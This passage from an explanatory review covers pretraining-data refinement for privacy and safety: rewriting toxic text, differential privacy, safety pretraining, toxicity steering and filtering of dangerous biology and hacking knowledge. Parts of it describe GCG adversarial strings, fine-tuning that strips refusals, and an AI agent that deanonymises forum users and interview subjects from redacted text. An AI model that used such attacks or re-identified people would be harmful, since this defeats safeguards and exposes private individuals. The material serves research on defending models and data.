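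Perspective, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity, gave the originals an average of 0.19 and the rewritten messages 0.13. Conversations that Gemini invented about subjects such as geocaching and antique mirrors scored 0.14, so by this measure the rewritten messages are about as inoffensive as ordinary chat.

The rewritten messages were also far more varied than the invented conversations. The average overlap between two texts, measured in shared pairs of neighbouring words, was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented ones. Each rewritten message starts from a different real message, so the model doesn't have to generate 100,000 subjects by itself.

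Toxicity scores don't measure whether a message is true. One abusive post claimed that 49% of people in England were leftists and that none of them had voted for Brexit. GDR rewrote it calmly, saying that 49% of English voters "identify as left-leaning" and that none of them voted for Brexit. The claim is false, since many Labour voters supported Brexit, but it now reads like a statistic from a news report. Rewriting toxic text can therefore make misinformation harder to recognise.

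The team next fine-tuned Flash 8B on the rewritten messages and asked it 5,000 questions about facts Gemini had listed, of which it answered 92% correctly. This is some evidence that useful knowledge survived the rewriting, though many of the questions were easy, such as which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu. According to aicatnews' *Generative Data Refinement*, a summary of the paper, the model had scored 88% before fine-tuning. If so, at most 4 percentage points came from the new training, and some of that gain may reflect practice with short, informal messages rather than new facts.

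Fine-tuning changed how the model wrote. When the researchers used Gemini Pro 1.5 to detect AI-written replies, it missed 4% of the original model's replies and 31% of the fine-tuned model's.

Jiang and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the raw messages, which is the most important comparison for this question. Without it, we can't tell how much knowledge the rewriting lost or how much toxic behaviour it prevented. They report toxicity scores for the training text but not for the trained model's replies. They also didn't compare a model pretrained on rewritten text with one pretrained on the original text, or on a corpus with the toxic messages removed.

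### How differential privacy differs

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result,

P(result from D₁) / P(result from D₂) ≤ e^ε

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. Someone who studies the trained model therefore learns very little about whether that person's data was in the training set. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) explains that developers can also generate synthetic text under this guarantee and train other models on it.

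GDR can't provide such a guarantee, because each rewritten document depends closely on one original. If the rewriting model misses a phone number, the number stays in the training data.

But differential privacy protects individuals, not secrets that many people share. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an AI company whose internal emails often mention the size of its newest model. Removing one employee's emails hardly changes what a model would learn, so a differentially private algorithm may still reveal the number. If 50 people's data contain the secret, the limit rises from e^ε to e^(50ε). With ε = 0.1, that is an increase from about 1.11 to about 148. GDR could remove the secret from all 50 people's data if the prompt identifies it and the model finds every mention.

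*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. The team fine-tuned two models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 5,000 artificial medical records and 100 planted ones. Each planted record named an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between 1 and 64 times. The team measured the probability the trained model gave that name when continuing the record or answering a question about the patient. They measured usefulness by how well the model predicted unseen records.

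- **Redaction** gave little protection. It removed names and addresses but left the invented medicines, because those aren't standard identifiers.
- **Differentially private training** limits how much each record can change the model and adds random noise. It greatly reduced leakage, even for records that appeared 64 times, but the model learned less about medical records in general.
- **Ordinary paraphrasing** gave a better balance, although its prompt told the rewriting model to preserve every medical fact.
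- **Privacy-aware rewriting**, which replaced rare details that might identify a patient, ranked better than ordinary paraphrasing on both privacy and usefulness.

The differentially private model used ε = 8, which gives a formal limit of e⁸, or nearly 3,000. This guarantee is weak even for a record that appears once, so the evidence for low leakage is again mainly experimental. Zhao and colleagues also used a single random seed, and their privacy test covers only one kind of secret.

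Privacy-aware rewriting can make a record less accurate. In the paper's example, the patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay, but the rewritten record replaces "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a cancer drug. A model trained on many records like this could learn false links between illnesses and treatments. When used for rewriting, GPT-5.5 protected privacy better than the small Qwen3.5-4B, but models trained on GPT-5.5's rewrites predicted unseen records less well.

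Reading the rewritten records isn't enough to judge these effects. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate the records for privacy and quality. Its privacy ratings closely matched the leakage measured after training (correlation 0.89), but its quality ratings had a correlation of −0.64 with usefulness, so text it rated higher for quality tended to produce worse models.

### Private facts spread across documents

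GDR checks each document separately, but several harmless documents can reveal a secret together. Suppose a rewriting model removes every mention of a new AI model's size from a company's emails. One email still includes the training compute, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and another includes the number of training tokens, 10 trillion. Training compute is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so anyone with both emails can work out that the model has about 100 billion parameters, even though each email passes the test h.

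People's identities can leak in the same way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and personal links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people and misidentified 25. Each search cost $1 to $4.

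People who openly link to their profiles are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. But the agent also identified participants in a set of interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it apparently identified nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to check these matches by hand, so the counts aren't certain. The useful clues were often details of the research projects, and the same details would make the interviews worth training on.

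These experiments don't measure what a trained model would reveal. The agent received a summary of everything one person had written, whereas a web corpus usually scatters a person's posts among billions of others. The risk is greater for email archives, medical histories and chat logs, which keep one person's text together and are among the private sources that GDR could make available for training.

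Jiang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A developer could give the rewriting model all of one person's documents at once and tell it to remove combinations of details that identify that person. That would take more compute, remove more of the specific detail that makes private text useful, and still not cover what other people had written about the same person. It may be safer not to train on some collections at all. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research reached a similar conclusion about supposedly anonymous databases, where the only generally effective protection was not to release them.

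## Does refined pretraining text produce a safer model?

Refining pretraining text can make a small model less likely to help with harmful requests, but removing the harmful text alone doesn't do this. In the main experiment, a model trained only on harmless pages complied with more harmful requests than one trained on the unrefined corpus. The improvement came from text the researchers added. Removal makes more sense for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, because a model can't repeat instructions it never learned.

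### Turning harmful pages into lessons

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless text, can undo this. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by changing the pretraining text. They refined a 600-billion-token corpus of FineWeb-Edu, code, mathematics and machine-written text, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch.

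They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of FineWeb pages for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5, with a short reason for each score. Two models that were cheaper to run then scored the full corpus: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which used the same prompt, and a much smaller classifier trained on the sample. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

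The team tried Llama-3.1-8B as a rater and rejected it. The model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The article included a joke about a "massive glowing ball sending radiation" at people, and the model's reason for the score was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

What happened to a page then depended on its score:

| Harm score | Text made from the page |
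|---|---|
| 0 | None; the page stays as it is |
| 1 to 3 | A rewritten version that explains why the subject is sensitive or harmful |
| 4 or 5 | A conversation in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with reasons, and an educational article based on that conversation |

Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the text using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the source is a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism. The printed excerpt adds context the original lacked but omits the town, the year and the number of victims.

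Maini and colleagues also tried labelling harmful text instead of replacing it. They inserted copies of a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, so the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the model generates an answer, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

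### What each step contributes

After pretraining, the team instruction-tuned every model on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to see whether training on harmless data would weaken the refusals. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. The general benchmark scores come from a separate test of the pretraining mixtures.

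| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training | Average of nine general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined corpus | 38.8% | 42.8 |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% | 42.9 |
| Markers added | 8.4% | not reported |

Removing the harmful pages made the model 5 points worse than leaving them in. Adding rewritten versions lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with removal, and by 5.2 points compared with the unrefined corpus. Adding the refusals and articles lowered it by another 13.6 points, so rewriting accounts for less than half of the improvement over removal, even before counting the effect of the markers.

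The 10.2 points may not all come from learning about harmful subjects. Llama-3.1-8B had already been trained to behave safely, and a model trained on 100 billion tokens of its writing may pick up its cautious manner whatever the subject. The gains on ethics tasks in Almeida's Portuguese experiments may have the same cause. To separate the two effects, researchers could have Llama rewrite harmless pages in the same 12 formats and add those to the harmless corpus instead.

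Before instruction tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Instruction tuning made all the models look about equally safe. Maini and colleagues describe the rates after tuning as near zero, but they also report that the standard model's rate later nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies it started at around 10%. Either way, a developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models would have seen little benefit from the refined text.

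The paper also tests whether a developer can add the markers later. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time on a model first trained with the markers during instruction tuning, compared with about 8% on the model trained with them throughout pretraining. This supports early intervention, but the model that had them from pretraining also trained on far more marked text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

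Refining the text barely reduced the model's general ability. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on harmless pages risks losing factual knowledge, but their benchmark average fell by just 0.1 points. Adding rewritten pages didn't restore factual knowledge. The score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was 35.2 with the unrefined corpus, 34.6 with harmless pages only and 33.0 with rewritten pages added. The evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed, as they mention a modest increase in their introduction but report none in their results section.

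The models are small, and none scored above 8% on GSM8K in the general tests. A model this weak may agree to a harmful request without being able to give useful help, so the attack success rate measures willingness more than danger. The fine-tuning also used only harmless examples. Someone who wanted to remove the safeguards would train on harmful ones, which the paper doesn't test.

### Early or late

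In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same refined text and model size to study timing. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start. Two others trained only on harmless pages at first, one for the first 20% of the run and the other for the first 60%, before receiving the same additions. A fourth trained only on harmless pages throughout.

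The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. The table shows which start gave the lowest attack success rate:

| Test | Ordinary generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | From the beginning |
| Against optimised attack text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

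The last row uses GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request so that a particular model complies.

Harmless pages alone were again a poor choice. With ordinary generation, the model that never saw the added text was the least safe of the four immediately after pretraining. The evidence for waiting until 20% is weaker. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can benefit from safety lessons, but in a chart of the results after mathematics training, starting at 0% and starting at 20% look similarly good. The error bands come from sampling each model's answers five times, apparently not from repeating the pretraining, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

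Introducing the added text later also meant using less of it, since a model that is 60% of the way through training has only 240 billion tokens left. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, but the same pattern could appear if a moderate amount works better than a small or large one. To test timing alone, they would need to give every model the same amount of added text and vary only when the model sees it.

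Starting earlier did not visibly harm general ability. The model with the earliest start averaged 37.2 over seven benchmarks, and the model trained only on harmless pages averaged 36.1. Almost all of this difference comes from TriviaQA, where they scored 12.7 and 6.0. On the other six benchmarks, they averaged 41.3 and 41.1. The gain on TriviaQA suggests that the added text supplied some facts, whereas the earlier paper found a small drop.

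None of the four models in this study began with the unrefined corpus, so the study doesn't test safe pretraining against later correction. It shows when to introduce explanations of harm to a model that has seen only harmless pages, but not whether those explanations could correct a model already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary web text, which is the situation most developers are in. Maini and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their standard model received its safety training only after pretraining and lost much of the benefit when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. But that safety training was a short instruction-tuning stage, not a long period of continued pretraining on refined text.

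### Why some toxic text may help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for including toxic text in the corpus without rewriting it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures of C4, a filtered web corpus, and posts from 4chan. They kept C4 fixed at about 20 billion tokens and varied the 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the mixture, training each version twice.

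They expected toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. It has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Eᵢ is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in training overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the team added more examples of it.

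How distinct the toxicity direction is matters for steering, which reduces toxicity by pushing the activations away from that direction as the model generates text. If the direction overlaps with the one for medicine, for example, steering would also make the model worse at medicine. If training on toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, steering should do less damage to other abilities.

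The table gives toxicity on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, followed by validation loss on ordinary web text. The toxicity scores come from the Perspective tool and run from 0 to 100. Lower is better for all three numbers.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
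| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the other model. With weak steering, it became much less toxic than the other model, with almost no increase in loss. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

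The advantage is less certain at higher steering strengths, because the same strength damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. The best comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, since their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

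Training methods that change the model permanently also worked better when the pretraining data included some 4chan text. After Li and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen (lower is better) and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers produced a much smaller difference, with scores of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 4chan model. In a test with 200 GCG attacks, strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, but this difference is only 15 prompts and could be due to chance.

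### Do these findings conflict?

The three studies agree that training only on harmless text prepares a model poorly for later safety work. After the same instruction tuning and mathematics training, the model that Maini and colleagues trained on the unrefined corpus was safer than the one trained on harmless pages, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 4chan. A model probably needs to learn what harmful text is before it can learn to avoid producing it. Even the best recipe in *Safety Pretraining* exposes the model to harmful passages, which it labels with markers.

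The studies seem to disagree about models fresh from pretraining, but they used different tests and different comparisons. Li and colleagues got their least toxic model from clean text, while Sam and colleagues got their least safe model from harmless pages. The toxicity test, Perspective, scores a text's tone, so it can miss politely worded instructions for fraud. Li and colleagues also compared clean text with raw 4chan posts, whereas Sam and colleagues compared harmless pages with a mixture full of refusals.

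It is still unclear whether the harmful text has to be raw. Maini and colleagues got a safer model from rewritten pages than from the unrefined corpus, which suggests that an explanation can teach the concept at least as well as the original. But they didn't try steering, which Li and colleagues tested without rewriting any text. A direct test would train four identical models on the same clean text, adding raw 4chan posts for one, marked posts for another, rewritten posts for a third and nothing for the fourth. The rewritten posts could come from Generative Data Refinement. All four models would then need the same later treatment.

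The choice also depends on whether the model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can turn off steering or SafeBeam. With the 4chan recipe, they would then have a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. Rewriting carries less of that risk because the model never learns to imitate the original posts. The 4chan result may also depend on scale, since larger models generally cope better with noisy text, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a large model.

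### Removing dangerous knowledge

Insults and dangerous knowledge in pretraining text need different treatment. Training on some insults is useful, because a model that can recognise an insult can avoid writing one. But if the text explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, a user may get around the model's refusals and obtain the method. A rewrite that adds a warning but keeps the method would leave that risk in place.

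The strongest evidence for removing harmful text from pretraining data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where anyone who downloads the model can recover it by fine-tuning. The team therefore filtered text related to dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, out of the training data for models with about 7 billion parameters.

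Training had two stages, first 500 billion tokens of general pretraining and then a final 50 billion. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project, the best version used a simple blocklist of terms for the first stage and a more careful multi-step filter for the second. The blocklist removed about 10% of the text. Using the blocklist for both stages removed slightly more dangerous knowledge but slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the academic test. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

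The filtered models did little better than guessing on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. Their general abilities hardly changed. They also resisted attempts to teach them this knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, a much harder test than the mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining*. This resistance suggests that the filter had kept the models from learning the knowledge, rather than just suppressing it in their answers.

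Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) replaced documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with other documents and trained models from scratch on the result. Both models in each comparison therefore trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop.

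Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing gives 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment couldn't have shown a large effect. Filtering also left two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The narrower target may explain part of the gap with *Deep Ignorance*, whose blocklist discarded a tenth of the corpus. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

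As with quality scoring, the most accurate classifier wasn't the most useful filter. On artificial test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, identified harmful text best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the team had Sonnet check the small model's decisions, filtering slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge. The small model worked better alone, possibly because real web pages look different from the artificial ones.

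### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some companies already filter the training text of the models they release. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related content when it trained its open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the most informative recent case because Moonshot measured the same model with and without filtering.

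Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. The model became better at breaking into software as that training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in mid-training (a late stage of training on selected text) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes). Moonshot removed both but kept general programming.

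In the test, the model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%. The removal therefore reversed about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still very capable at hacking, and anyone can download it.

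This is only weak evidence about filtering pretraining text, because the removal didn't change the original pretraining corpus, from which Kimi K3 had presumably already learned a lot about security. The test also measures a skill, while WMDP mostly measures recall. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same abilities as fixing one, so a developer can't remove much of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts, which a filter can find and delete.

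### Separating knowledge without discarding it

Filtering removes knowledge for every user, including researchers who need it for vaccines or software security. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason and describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a removable group of artificial neurons for each dangerous subject. Training on virology text, for example, changes only the virology group. Developers can then delete the group to remove most of that knowledge, or keep it in a version for approved users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

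At seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the text out before training, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do harm. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its Claude models.

It's still uncertain how well any of these methods would work in the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did as badly on the removed subject as a model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. But a much more capable model might infer the missing facts from the general science still in its training data. Anthropic notes that some dangerous abilities may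 be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate.

A model with web access can look up what a filter removed from its pretraining text. Someone planning an attack could also give it the missing papers, and a model with a good grasp of general biology might understand them well enough to help. Filtering still makes this harder, especially when the information is difficult to find, but developers who give a model search tools also need to control what it reads and how it answers.
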